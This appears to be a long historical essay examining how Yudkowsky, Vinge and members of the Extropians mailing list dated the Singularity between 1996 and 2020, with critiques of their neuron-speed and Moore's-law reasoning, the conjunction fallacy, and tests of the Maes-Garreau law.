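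Fehlinger couldn't see how it would happen. He expected the desktop computers of 2008 to run at 10 gigahertz, with gigabytes of memory, and thought they would still be too crude to match a brain, even if someone combined all the computers on the planet. He hoped instead for a new kind of hardware, such as three-dimensional chips or molecular computers. He asked whether Yudkowsky was also counting on new hardware, or on a breakthrough in software.

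### Yudkowsky's four reasons

Yudkowsky answered the same day. He told Fehlinger not to stop paying the mortgage, because the range still went up to 2020, but said 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. His main reason was that he had once pictured the whole human race linking its computers to build a seed AI, but had since "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network", a cluster of ordinary computers working together.

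He also believed that human-level intelligence needed 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power than he had thought, because neurons fire so slowly. He said, without giving examples, that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and that cognitive science, commercial AI and the spread of the Singularity idea had too, to a lesser extent. Faster nanotechnology might bring better computers, but in his plan of the year before it was mainly a danger that AI had to beat. It was therefore more a reason to hurry than evidence that AI would succeed.

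Yudkowsky's remaining reason was that he had begun to ask a different question. He used to wonder how ludicrous it was to imagine ever collecting Social Security, the American state pension. Now he asked when he had to do something if he wanted to do it before the Singularity. A late, safe date was enough for the pension question, since he was born in 1979 and even 2035 would come before his retirement, but he needed an early date to plan a project. Someone who thought the Singularity would probably come between 2008 and 2025 could give either year, depending on the question, without changing his mind. This may explain some of the seventeen-year move, though Yudkowsky's dismissal of 2025 shows that his expectations had changed as well.

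### The argument from slow neurons

A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, while a good personal computer in 2001 ran at about a billion cycles a second. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain has to use enormous numbers of neurons in parallel to do in one step what a fast processor could do in many quick steps with far less hardware. He compared this to running a spreadsheet on a 200-hertz processor, which would need "a massive amount of parallel power".

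He didn't show how this changed the date, but the size of the effect is easy to illustrate with the doubling time of 18 months from his 1996 letter:

- A factor of 1,000 is about 10 doublings, or 15 years, which moves 2025 back to 2010.
- A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings, or 20 years, which moves 2025 back to 2005.

The year 2008 falls between the two, so the neuron argument could account for the whole change. If the argument was wrong, the rest of his case depended almost entirely on his confidence that he could write the program.

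The slowness of neurons doesn't by itself reduce the computing needed to match the brain. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) wrote that the brain has a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse handles 200 signals a second, the total is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, within a factor of five of his old estimate of 10¹⁷. The figure of 200 signals a second already accounts for slow neurons. A processor that runs five million times faster than a neuron could imitate many neurons in turn, but the total number of operations would be the same.

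Yudkowsky therefore also had to claim that the brain wastes most of its operations because it can't take enough steps in a row. Some tasks do involve this kind of waste. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a million, a computer can look at the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 20 comparisons. A machine with time for only one step would have to compare the name with all million entries at once, which is 50,000 times as much work. But brightening a picture of a million points takes a million operations at any processor speed.

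He gave no evidence that thinking is more like searching the list than brightening the picture. In 2008, a commenter on the post *hard takeoff* guessed the opposite, that the brain uses parallel methods suited to its neurons, so 200 hertz is fast enough unless a task needs more than about 100 steps in sequence. Yudkowsky also called the brain's operations "intrinsically serial". Taken strictly, that can't be right, because if every step needs the result of the one before, extra neurons can't combine the steps into one unless the brain has stored the answers in advance.

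Yudkowsky's new estimate was more reasonable than his argument for it. Dividing 10¹⁷ by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations per second, which are Moravec's estimates from 1988 and 1998. Moravec had based them on robot-vision programs, so they already assumed efficient code in place of simulated neurons. Yudkowsky reached the same numbers by a different method, but he knew Moravec's work, so the agreement is only weak support for his estimate.

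Modern AI gives a better test. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, explains why comparing a chip's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate is misleading. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, each of which requires about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence. A chip running at about a billion cycles per second needs roughly 100 microseconds to do one of these efficiently. Each token therefore takes about 20 milliseconds, which gives about 50 tokens a second, not far from human reading speed. The chip's great advantage is that it does so much arithmetic at once. Engineers got these systems to work by using massive parallelism, the feature of the brain that Yudkowsky had hoped to do without.

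The same post estimates that one token takes 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations. At 50 tokens a second, the model needs 5 × 10¹² to 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, which overlaps with Yudkowsky's revised range. The comparison is rough, since the models of that time were well below human level at many things, and the post's own estimate for the brain is higher, at about 10¹⁵. It also covers only running a finished model. Training one takes far more computing, which Yudkowsky's estimate did not account for.

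### Affordable computers and an unwritten program

Brian Atkins, who in 1997 had worried that software would hold back the Singularity, was now a director of the Singularity Institute. He told Fehlinger that computing power was "not going to be a problem" in 2008. He expected chips of about 20 gigahertz by then and was almost sure there would be some kind of molecular electronics. Clock speeds later levelled off at about 5 gigahertz, so both he and Fehlinger were too optimistic about the chips.

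His conclusion was still plausible if Yudkowsky's new estimate was right. In the same discussion, a member using the name nde_plume estimated that $500 would buy a computer board that could perform about 10⁹ operations per second. At that price, 10¹³ operations per second would have cost $5 million in 2001. If the price of computing halved every 18 months, the same speed would cost about $200,000 by January 2008, and 10¹⁴ operations per second would cost about $2 million. These figures exclude networking and electricity, but a small organisation could hope to raise such sums.

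nde_plume thought computers might already be cheaper than people. The calculation started from Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ operations per second and reduced it because an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends half of that communicating. It then allowed a tenth of the brain for conscious thought, and halved the result twice more because people think about one thing at a time and evolved to pick berries and spear rabbits. That left 2.5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per second. At $80,000 a year, an engineer supplied about 100 trillion operations per dollar, compared with 180 trillion from the cheap computer.

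The last three reductions were guesses, and together they amount to a factor of 40. Without them, the engineer is about twenty times cheaper than the computer. At 18 months per doubling, progress would close that gap in six or seven years, so on this reasoning hardware would be cheap enough by 2008 either way. But nde_plume drew no date from this, arguing that software lagged so far behind hardware, and AI had so many unsolved problems, that guessing when a program could replace an engineer was "a crap shoot".

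Yudkowsky's date therefore depended on his belief that he knew how to write the program. Samantha Atkins, a software engineer on the list, wrote "Where is the beef?" and asked where he had written down the design, who would fund and staff the project, and whether anyone had reviewed his theory about neurons.

Yudkowsky replied that he had said only that he *thought* he knew how to do it. He had not produced a detailed architecture, raised the money or hired any engineers. Before the Institute could look for funding and staff, it had to get tax-exempt status, and he had to develop the design far enough for engineers to start on it. He said he was visibly closer to the "first line of code" than a couple of years earlier, and pointed to the improvements in *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his design document. He said he wasn't "making a career out of that argument" about neurons, any more than he had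 with the one about 10¹⁷ operations per second. He saw his job as choosing the best argument available and making his best guess from it.

Samantha Atkins answered that Yudkowsky was betting his whole strategy on such arguments, so as many competent people as possible should check them. She was right. He was asking people to support a project partly because its goal was so close, and that requires a better-tested argument than a private guess does. His own list of steps also made 2008 look early. That date left seven years to finish the design, find the money, hire people, write the program and let it improve itself, and the design was still under way.

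Another member, Chris Hibbert, thought she was being too hard on him. Hibbert pointed out that Fehlinger had only asked Yudkowsky why he had changed his estimate, and had not asked him to convince anyone else. Hibbert found some of the reasoning "speculative and optimistic at best", but he argued that someone who must finish a project before the Singularity should plan around a cautiously early date, which is a good defence of 2008 as a planning date. Samantha Atkins replied that if she thought winning the race was critical, she would be recruiting people and sharing working plans, and that a project due to deliver in "a mere 7 years" needed them.

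Fehlinger also had doubts about the design, and in April 2001 he complained that he couldn't tell from *Coding a Transhuman AI* whether Yudkowsky thought intelligence was made of language or merely produced it, because the document contained "frustratingly vague hints" of both. Yudkowsky joked that this must make him a "post-post-cognitivist". That year the Institute was developing Flare, a programming language for building the seed AI. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes a passage from Flare's documentation that promises solutions to problems no other language could realistically solve.

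*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* presents Yudkowsky's theory as it stood in 2002. He divided a mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, each built on the one before. He argued that earlier AI researchers had failed because they looked for a single principle behind intelligence, when it needs many specialised parts working together. He also suggested a rule for the field, that the problem is "always harder and deeper than it looks", even after one takes the rule into account. He was writing about the design of minds in general, but the rule, if true, also applies to a schedule that ends in 2008.

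### A forecast or a target

The Singularity Institute's best guess was that its final-stage AI would become smarter than people "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The Institute immediately added that this was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. The estimate covered only the Institute's own AI, and somebody else might have built one earlier or later. Most readers now know the quotation from *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which dates it to 2001. The Institute's website already gave 2008 or 2010 as the probable time in October 2000, so Yudkowsky had changed his date at least three months before he explained the change to Fehlinger.

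Yudkowsky sometimes denied that he made forecasts at all. In an undated statement, known only from a quotation that a reader posted online years later, he wrote that he did not "project" when the Singularity would occur but had a "target date". He wanted it to happen in 2005, and thought he would have a reasonable chance of achieving this through AI if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year. That was about a thousand times the yearly budget he had proposed in his plan for a small team. He added that the Institute would like to finish "in 2008 or so". The mention of the Institute suggests that he wrote the statement in 2000 or later.

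Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in *The Plan to Singularity*, which does survive. In a 1999 message, he wrote that AI researchers would need until 2020 to "think their way out of a cardboard box if I'm not running things", and that he would like to have it done by 2005. He therefore hoped his own leadership would save about fifteen years.

This also explains his impatience with Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of the Singularity. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, a message to his SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) complained that Kurzweil wanted only to predict the Singularity, never to influence it. Yudkowsky had heard him predict superhuman AI for 2029 but say the Singularity would not start to "tear the fabric of human understanding" until 2040. Yudkowsky found the delay bizarre, because he expected superhuman minds to speed up technology at once. He thought Kurzweil trusted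 his curves so completely that he ignored the effect anyone's actions could have.

Although Yudkowsky was trying to bring about superintelligence, he also estimated when it would arrive. On 15 October 2001 he told the Extropians that he was "quantitative and probabilistic". He described a probability curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020, assuming that the Singularity Institute existed and there was no nuclear war or similar disaster. By then 2008 was both the Institute's goal and close to the year he thought most probable, so Hibbert's defence of 2008 as a cautious planning date no longer fully described Yudkowsky's view.

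### Whether to name a year in public

Andrew Lias was the member who wrote in October 2000 that the Singularity might come by 2020, in 2520 or tomorrow. Leitl, who had criticised the shrinking doublings in 1996, replied that this was too harsh and that people could surely assign probabilities. Barring a major war, asteroid or other catastrophe, he expected the probability to peak around 2020 or slightly later. He would be "genuinely surprised" if the Singularity hadn't happened before 2050, and invited people to tell him if it hadn't, either at the old people's home or in a note left by the dewar, the flask in which cryonics companies keep frozen bodies.

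Lias admitted that he would be surprised too and that he had private guesses, but he wouldn't stake his reputation on them. Evangelicals who announce a date for the rapture look foolish when it passes, and then nobody listens to anything else they say. He thought the Singularity might be very dangerous and wanted people to take warnings about it seriously, so even "Sometime in the 21st Century" seemed to him risky to say in public. He preferred to say that it might well happen within their lifetimes.

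A year later Leitl joked that anyone who predicted 2040 or 2050 could avoid embarrassment by escaping into an old people's home or a cryonics dewar. Yudkowsky replied seriously that he didn't want to look foolish either, because his causes might lose support. But he wrote that people who couldn't bear to be publicly wrong would end up planning for 2040. He thought the years from 2005 to 2020 covered "nine-tenths of the probability spectrum", or 2005 to 2025 without an organised effort to bring about the Singularity. He accepted that he might be wrong, but called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, unless there was a nuclear war or a revolt against technology.

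Lias and Yudkowsky were both partly right. A forecaster who gives a range and a probability can learn from the result, and both of Yudkowsky's ranges have since ended without a Singularity. If he had followed Lias's advice, there would be little to check. But he could have named a year with less certainty. In June 1999 he gave a 95% probability that ordinary human life would end between 2005 and 2040. By October 2001 he put 90% on a range that ended twenty years earlier. The reasons he had given Fehlinger for expecting an earlier date were an unfinished design, an untested argument about neurons and unspecified progress in other fields. These might justify moving the most probable year, but they were a poor basis for almost ruling out everything after 2025.

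The extension to 2025 also shows how his view of his own importance had changed. In 1999 he had hoped to save fifteen years by running the work himself. Now he expected an organised drive, which he thought essential, to take only five years off the end of the range.

In January 2002, Smigrodzki asked whether Yudkowsky was the person predicting 2006. He had already searched the archives, and reported that a year earlier Yudkowsky had put the Singularity between 2008 and 2025. He asked if anything had changed. Smigrodzki had probably misread the reply to Fehlinger, where 2008 is the expected date, 2020 is the end of the range, and 2025 appears only as a year too late to take seriously. Yudkowsky didn't remember making that prediction but took Smigrodzki's word for it. He wrote that his current range was 2005 to 2020, "with the more likely range being 2008-2015".

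## What the forecasters said as the dates passed, 2003 to 2020

Yudkowsky soon disowned nearly everything he had written in the years when he made his forecasts. On his homepage, he tells readers to treat anything from "2001 or earlier" as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." The page mentions the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a name the Singularity Institute took in 2013, so he wrote this version that year or later. In an older version, which a reader copied into a comment, he called his early writing "horrifically obsolete" and said 2002 and 2003 were "an iffy call".

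Accounts of the cut-off differ because Yudkowsky gave more than one. On the same site's page about the Singularity, he describes everything dated 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete". In May 2006 he said he had to start his futurism again in 2003. The choice of cut-off affects only one of his forecasts, the range of 2005 to 2020, which he gave in January 2002, between the cut-offs. He had named 2025, 2008 and 2010 before the end of 2001.

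This disavowal is too broad to show much about what he thought of the dates, because he doesn't list the opinions he gave up, and he kept some of his earlier ones. On the homepage he still expects technology to produce minds smarter than people "very shortly", though he adds that he means on a historical scale, which could be a century. He is a little more specific on the Singularity page, where he writes that the kind of Singularity he works on "has little to do with Moore's Law", which he had used to calculate the dates 2021 and 2025.

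### The error he confessed to in 2008

In September 2008 Yudkowsky began a series of autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson. The posts later moved to LessWrong, the community site he founded. The LessWrong Wiki page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* lists eleven of them. By coincidence, 2008 was the year he had calculated in 1997 as the most probable and named again in 2001. In five of the posts he describes how he changed his mind about AI, without mentioning 2008 or any other forecast year.

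The main error Yudkowsky describes is his belief that a superintelligence would be good. He had already told the SL4 list in December 2004, in a message about bias, that he had been "so mistaken" about this. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs his 1997 argument. If life has no meaning, every outcome has zero value, so people can ignore this possibility when choosing what to do. If life does have a meaning, humans have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence that can. By this argument, anyone who objected that the superintelligence might wipe out humanity was saying either that this would be right or that nothing was right. He had assumed that any mind that discovered a moral truth would act on it.

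In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky recalled that until 2000 he had treated progress towards superintelligence as "a pure good without a hint of danger". This seems to contradict his March 1999 message, in which he said it was a coin flip whether superhuman minds would treat humanity well. But by the 1997 argument, an AI could kill everyone and still be doing the right thing, so he could have believed both. His memory may also have been wrong, since he wrote in 2008 that he couldn't stand reading his old work and wasn't sure what year some events had happened. The list archives are better evidence of what he believed at the time.

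He began working on "Friendly AI", AI with goals that are good for people, as a backup in case the old argument failed. He gave up that argument around late 2002, though the wiki dates the final change to 2003. According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection while writing a science fiction story about a device that forces a chosen outcome without thinking. He noticed that all three push the future into a narrow range of possibilities, and that an AI could do this for any goal its designers gave it. He then saw that his 1997 design would have destroyed humanity and filled the universe with computers that had no programs to run, and he asked how he had missed this "for six damned years".

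### What he said about haste

He came closer to discussing the arrival date of superintelligence when he wrote about why he had been in such a hurry.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled a debate in 1997 or 1998 about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnology. When others proposed walls of diamond, he pointed out that diamond can't withstand a nuclear weapon, and realised for the first time that humanity might not survive. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, so researchers should develop it at full speed. He admitted that he had already planned to do this and now had "a different reason".

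This changes how to read his 2000 plan, in which a later date for nanotechnology should have given him more time to build an AI. If he had wanted AI as soon as possible anyway, a later date might not have changed what he did. In 2008 he did not say that he had expected nanotechnology too early, and he still described it as a threat that could cause extinction.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he should have stopped and admitted he didn't know how to build an AI. Above all, he hadn't grasped on a gut level that a mistake could kill him. He had also wanted to say he was ready to write code, partly because people in the field respected that. In January 2001, when Samantha Atkins questioned his date of 2008, he had told her that he was visibly closer to the "first line of code". That date depended on his belief that he knew how to build the program, so when he gave up the belief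 he lost the best reason for the date, although he didn't draw this conclusion in the post. He made fun of AI entrepreneurs who promised investors returns in five years, although he had once told Hanson that he could build a transhuman intelligence himself in five years with enough resources.

Yudkowsky also regretted "thinking that saying 'best guess' excused anything". He was referring to his theories of intelligence and morality, but he had used the same phrase for the CRNS dates in his plan. As advice about forecasting, this goes too far, because a planner who doesn't know when a technology will arrive has to use some guess. The planner can allow for error by giving a wider range than Yudkowsky gave for nanotechnology.

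The posts therefore contain much regret about safety, some about haste, and none about a particular date. His best-known discussion of the dates came in 2021.

### The message of May 2006

Yudkowsky had come closer to retracting his forecasts in a message to the SL4 list on 3 May 2006. Bob Seidensticker had asked what to do about irresponsible predictions that the public believed. Yudkowsky replied that it would be easier to build an AI than to stop people predicting when one would arrive. He added that Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* contained "far, far too many details to be true".

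His criticism was based on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described a woman called Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second answer can't be more probable:

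P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, because the invasion supplied a plausible reason for the suspension.

The same thing can happen with the Singularity. Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone will create AI by a certain year and, if they do, a 50% chance that it comes from reverse-engineering the brain. The chance of AI arriving this way by then is 30%. If we add that people will by then have merged with their machines, and give this a 50% chance if the rest is true, the chance of the whole story falls to 15%. A reader may still find the story more convincing than the prediction of AI alone, because it explains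 how AI would arrive and what would become of people.

Yudkowsky acknowledged a weakness in this criticism. A physics textbook is also full of details, so to show that Kurzweil was wrong, he would have to argue against a particular detail, which he didn't do in the message. He also declined to blame the mistake on Kurzweil not having read the research, since giving a reason would add another claim that could be wrong.

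Yudkowsky then mentioned that he had learned about this research only in 2003, and "had to throw out all my futurism from previous years and start over". His futurism included his dates, so this at least indirectly retracted them. But he didn't name any forecasts or say which ones had suffered from the fallacy. Most of the message came from a chapter he was writing for a book on global catastrophes, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006). He put a draft of the chapter online that August.

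### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher on the list, replied about two hours later in *The Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy* (Loosemore, 2006), arguing that the students might have been answering a different question. In ordinary conversation, someone who offers "bank teller and feminist" and "bank teller" as alternatives usually means the second to exclude feminists. If there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller, and an 80% chance that she is a feminist if so, then there is a 4% chance that she is a feminist bank teller and a 1% chance that she is a bank teller who isn't a feminist. On this reading, the students were right to rank "bank teller and feminist" as more likely.

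That explanation doesn't work when each group sees only one of the questions. Yudkowsky had given another such example, in which students thought a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the group asked about floods had never thought of earthquakes, while the other group mostly judged how likely a severe earthquake was. He offered this as a possible explanation that needed testing.

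If he was right about the floods, the students still made a mistake, because they left out one of the ways a flood can happen. But they may have rated the simple event too low rather than the detailed one too high. The experiment shows that the two estimates are inconsistent, but not which one is wrong. Readers who find Kurzweil's detailed story more likely than "someone will create AI" might therefore need to raise their estimate for AI.

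Yudkowsky's message also included an experiment that is harder to explain away. A die has four green faces and two red ones. Students could win $25 if the sequence they chose appeared when the experimenters rolled it 20 times. Two of the choices were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer one can't appear without the shorter one, and the chances on any particular set of rolls are:

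- Shorter sequence: (1/3)⁴ × 2/3 = 0.82%
- Longer sequence: 2/3 × 0.82% = 0.55%

Of 125 students, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it has more green, like the die. Conversational habits can't easily explain this, since both sequences were fully specified and the students were betting on them. When the experimenters explained the argument, 76% of those they asked agreed and switched.

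Loosemore was more persuasive about futurists. He argued that they often give several partly independent reasons for expecting something, without meaning that every reason has to hold. In that case, more detail can make the conclusion more likely. If three independent routes to AI each have a 30% chance of succeeding by a certain year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A forecast that needs all three to succeed has less than a 3% chance of being right. Someone criticising Kurzweil's book has to work out which details are steps in a single story and which are alternatives, and Yudkowsky hadn't done this.

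### Yudkowsky's own scenarios

The conjunction fallacy is a reasonable objection to some of what Yudkowsky wrote between 1997 and 2000, since each added detail makes a future easier to picture but makes that exact story less likely. Yudkowsky (1998) described *Singularity Analysis* as a series of "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity, a subject he had called futile to discuss two years earlier. Accepting the whole picture means accepting all the guesses together. In June 1999 he imagined Zyvex two months ahead of the US government and volunteers finishing an AI at about four in the morning.

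But the probabilities he gave that month did not depend on those details. Either a war or an AI would have counted, so his range included the kind of alternatives Loosemore described.

*The Plan to Singularity* is harder to judge. Yudkowsky called it a "concrete visualization" of what people would have to do to reach the Singularity. A plan has to be specific, and he said that 2010 was a target, not the most likely date. But meeting the target required several things to all go well, and a reader could easily find the sequence more plausible than it was.

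By October 2001 Yudkowsky was forecasting a Singularity, with a 90% probability that it would come between 2005 and 2020. The Singularity Institute still had to finish the design, raise money, hire people and write the program, which then had to improve itself. If the Institute's success had been the only way to a Singularity, each of these five steps would have needed about a 98% chance of success, given that the earlier ones had succeeded, for the overall chance to be 90%. The chances needed were somewhat lower because other groups might also have built an AI. But Yudkowsky thought the world needed an organised effort to have the best chance, and he was building the Institute to be that effort.

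Many of his other errors had nothing to do with conjunctions. Someone who had learned only to avoid detailed stories could still have fitted a line to two forecasts, allowed no time for writing the software, or been too sure when a single invention would arrive.

### AI without a timetable

Yudkowsky gave a more relevant criticism of his old methods in a 2016 interview with the science writer John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. "I don't think you can time AI with Moore's Law," he told Horgan. He said AI was a software problem, and the threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software became capable of strong self-improvement. Nobody had a graph of progress towards that point or knew where it was, so nobody could know whether it was near or far away. He thought this ignorance called for a wide range of dates.

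This is almost the reverse of Yudkowsky's position in 2001, when he called a Singularity in 2050 "absurd". It also matches McCarthy's 1976 statement that faster computers wouldn't guarantee human-level AI. Yudkowsky presented it as a disagreement with Kurzweil and didn't mention that he had once used Moore's law the same way.

He had also become more careful about runaway self-improvement. He asked Horgan to suppose that an AI makes an improvement of size δ, which helps it find another of size kδ, then k²δ, and so on. If k is one-half, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first, and the process peters out. If k stays above 1 for long enough, each gain is larger than the last and the AI may reach superintelligence. In 1996 he had assumed that every doubling of computer speed would take the same amount of research. Now he treated the size of the returns as an empirical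 question. He still expected them to be large, partly because chess programs had kept improving after they passed human players. The chess example is some evidence for a rapid takeoff, but it doesn't indicate when one would start.

Hanson had been asking about these returns since 1996. He and Yudkowsky debated them at length on their blog in late 2008, and debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. They mainly argued about whether a self-improving AI could quickly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. They could argue about this without agreeing on a year, so the failure of the early forecasts did little to settle it.

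### Vinge and the "Age of Failed Dreams"

Vinge spoke about the Singularity at a conference in September 2005, the first year of his forecast range. In his notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called it "not at all a sure thing", but the most likely non-catastrophic scenario. He did not repeat his claim that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The claim had held up so far, since the Singularity had not come before 2005, but nearly everyone outside the Extropians would have predicted that too.

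His new wording was weaker than it may sound. The Singularity could be the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and still probably not happen, for example if the chance of a catastrophe was 40%, the chance of a Singularity 35% and the chance of anything else 25%. He also asked his audience to assume that computers would keep improving exponentially for "another few decades". Three decades from 2005 would run to 2035, past the end of his range.

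Clemmensen's deadline of 2006 had passed by February 2007, when Vinge gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* for a seminar series on long-term thinking. Vinge (2007) still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the "near future", but he spent the talk on the alternatives. He thought one plausible reason the Singularity might not happen was that nobody would work out how to write the software.

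In 1998 Vinge had suggested that software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware power. Now he described how this could eventually stop hardware from improving too. Large software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Customers who couldn't make use of faster computers would stop buying them, manufacturers would slow down, and Moore's law would end even if engineers had reached no physical limit. Research on new materials would then stagnate, partly because scientists lacked the next generation of computers. In this scenario progress would stop for lack of demand, rather than because of the chemistry of silicon, as Finney had predicted in 1997.

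Vinge called the early years of this future the "Age of Failed Dreams". He saw three possible outcomes after that: a nuclear war that destroyed civilisation, a golden age lasting thousands of years, or repeated collapses and recoveries. He thought repeated collapses were much more plausible than the golden age, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space so that a single disaster couldn't kill everyone.

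His account usefully described signs that people could look for. Demand for hardware did not disappear. In the 2010s engineers found that neural networks improved when trained on more processors, so companies bought more. This is evidence against the Age of Failed Dreams, although it doesn't show that the Singularity will arrive by 2030.

Vinge set one scene of a future without the Singularity in 2040, ten years after the end of his forecast range. He may have wanted a margin for error, or just a round number, since in 1998 he had imagined explaining the failure in 2050. In the scene, elderly nerds wander around old people's homes asking, "But ... but, where's the Singularity?" Leitl had made much the same joke to the Extropians in 2000.

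## Do people predict what they hope to live to see?

The elderly nerds in Vinge's 2007 talk had expected the Singularity to arrive before they died. That same year, Kevin Kelly of *Wired* proposed that most people who forecast a technology they hope for place it within their own lifetimes. He called this the Maes-Garreau law. It is the best-known psychological explanation for early forecasts of superintelligence, but there is little evidence for it, and it poorly explains why some people chose 2006 and 2008 as arrival dates.

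### Maes's talk and Kelly's list

Kelly took the idea from Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. In "The Maes-Garreau Point", a post on his blog The Technium, he explained that some of her colleagues hoped to live forever by copying their minds into computers. They thought the first superhuman AI would soon develop the technology, so they only had to stay alive until the Singularity. Maes noticed that they expected it to arrive just before they were likely to die. She presented this in a 1993 talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", at Ars Electronica, an art and technology festival in Linz.

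The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who attended Maes's talk, recalled in his book *Flesh and Machines* that she had found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted the copying of minds. She plotted their predicted dates against the years when they would turn seventy, and the two matched for every person. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprinted the passage.

Nobody can check Maes's finding, because she did not write up the talk or keep the data. The festival catalogue's contents list (Ars Electronica, 1993) includes pieces by Maes, Brooks and Kelly, but hers is called "Building Artificial Creatures". According to Ars Electronica's *Genetic Art*, the festival held a symposium on immortality, so she may have given the talk there. A match for every person would be remarkable, and Brooks may have made a looser pattern sound exact.

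The journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope and thought it affected predictions of other technologies too. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau Point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the forecaster's lifetime. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within the Maes-Garreau Point".

Kelly's law is a weaker claim than Maes's. If a 30-year-old expects to live to 80, any date in the next fifty years fits Kelly's law, while Maes's pattern requires a date near the end of that period. Kelly also suggested a cause other than hope, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so picture the future as happening before it.

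With a researcher's help, Kelly collected all the predictions of the Singularity he could find, along with the forecasters' birth dates. Even on the generous assumption that every forecaster would live to 100, only half of the predictions, rather than most, placed the Singularity within the forecaster's lifetime.

Commenters on LessWrong found worse problems in the individual entries. Kelly gave no references for his dates, and he had reduced broad forecasts to single years:

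| Forecaster | Kelly's date | What the forecaster had said, according to the commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2004 | a broad distribution over the 21st century, with much of the probability later still |
| Yudkowsky | 2005 | the low end of a range |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | the Singularity in 2045, but life-extending technology in the decade before |
| Minsky | 2070 | most likely in "5 to 500" years |

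Kelly used the early end of Yudkowsky's range but not of Minsky's. Correcting Yudkowsky's entry would not affect the law, since his range ended in 2020, when he would be 41, but correcting Bostrom's entry might, because much of his probability distribution lies beyond any ordinary lifespan. One commenter also noticed that the list left out Good and Turing, along with well-known scientists who expected superintelligent machines only long after their own deaths. Kelly had probably missed people who didn't use the word "Singularity".

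### Tests on a larger collection

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on many more predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 indicated when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to one year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If someone had predicted only superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged. Under these rules, Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 becomes 2012 and Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 becomes 2017. This is fairer than Kelly's method, though it still ignores how unsure each forecaster was.

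They could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death, so they concluded that the law was false for these data.

The figure of 22% means little unless we know how many dates would land there by chance. A 57-year-old who predicts AI in 23 years has named the year he turns 80, whether or not he was thinking about death. In the comments on Armstrong's earlier post, *AI timeline predictions* (2012), Kaj Sotala listed the gap between the predicted date and the expected death for 37 people, using each person's earliest prediction and assuming that everyone would live to 80. The gaps ran from 41 years before death to 184 years after it.

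Six of the 37 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's death, and 14 fell within ten years. The periods of the same length just before and after contain only six and five dates, so the dates bunch somewhat around the end of life. This may be an accident of the forecasters' ages. A reader asked how many predicted dates would fall within the forecaster's lifetime if ages and predictions were paired at random, and the answer was roughly as many as in the real data.

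The same list shows that Kelly's weaker version, that most predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime, depends on the assumed lifespan. If people live to 100, as Kelly assumed, about 27 of the 37 forecasters expected AI by the time they died. If they live to 80, 18 did, which is just under half.

A research group that studies AI forecasts later corrected the collection. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out survey summaries, duplicates, and predictions that the same person repeated within ten years. With these and other changes, it has 65 predictions instead of 95. The group did not repeat Armstrong and Sotala's test, but it measured whether older people predict AI sooner. If everyone named the year of their own expected death, then

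years until AI = expected lifespan − present age

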